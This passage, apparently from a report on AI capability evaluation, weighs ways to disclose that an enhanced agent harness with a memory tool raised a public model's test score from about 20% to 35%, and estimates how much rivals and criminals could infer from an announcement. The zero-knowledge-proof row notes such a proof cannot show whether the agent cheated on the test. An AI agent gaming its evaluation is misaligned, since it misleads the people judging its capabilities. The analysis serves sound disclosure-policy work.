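| Delay | Both scores now, the tool later | The same, unless it gets the tool early | Both scores now, and the design once it is less useful |
| Tiered access | Both scores | The tool and the transcripts | Both scores, and the design if someone leaks it |
| Outside reviewer | An independent expert believes the gain is real | The same, plus the reviewer's reasons if they are shared in confidence | That the improvement is worth looking for |
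| New challenges | The agent solved about 35 of 100 new tasks | The same, without relying on the evaluator's word | That a harness this good exists |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret harness scored 35% on a fixed test | The same, but not whether the agent cheated | That a harness this good exists |

### What rivals learn from the announcement alone

Every way of publishing the 35% result gives a rival some help, even if it reveals no code. Suppose a similar improvement would be worth 100 units to a rival, and looking for one would cost 40. If the rival thinks it has a 30% chance of success, the search has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, so it doesn't look. If the announcement raises that estimate to 80%, the expected value becomes 40, and the search is worthwhile.

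Naming the memory tool helps the rival further. Suppose the rival thinks ten parts of the harness are equally likely to be responsible, and each takes two weeks to investigate. It would need about 11 weeks on average to reach the right one, but only two if it knew which part to investigate.

Leaving out the 20% score from an ordinary harness doesn't fully conceal the improvement. The model is public, so a rival with a similar task can test the model on it in an ordinary harness, get about 20%, and infer that the evaluator has a better harness. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to hide which model it tested or publish only the lower score, and either would make the warning much less useful.

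A leading laboratory that already expects better harnesses to exist, and was going to rework its agent's memory anyway, would learn little from an announcement that somebody else had succeeded. Smaller developers and criminals would gain more, because they lack the resources to explore every idea. Withholding the code can't remove this part of the harm, so the evaluator has to weigh it against the value of warning people about the danger.
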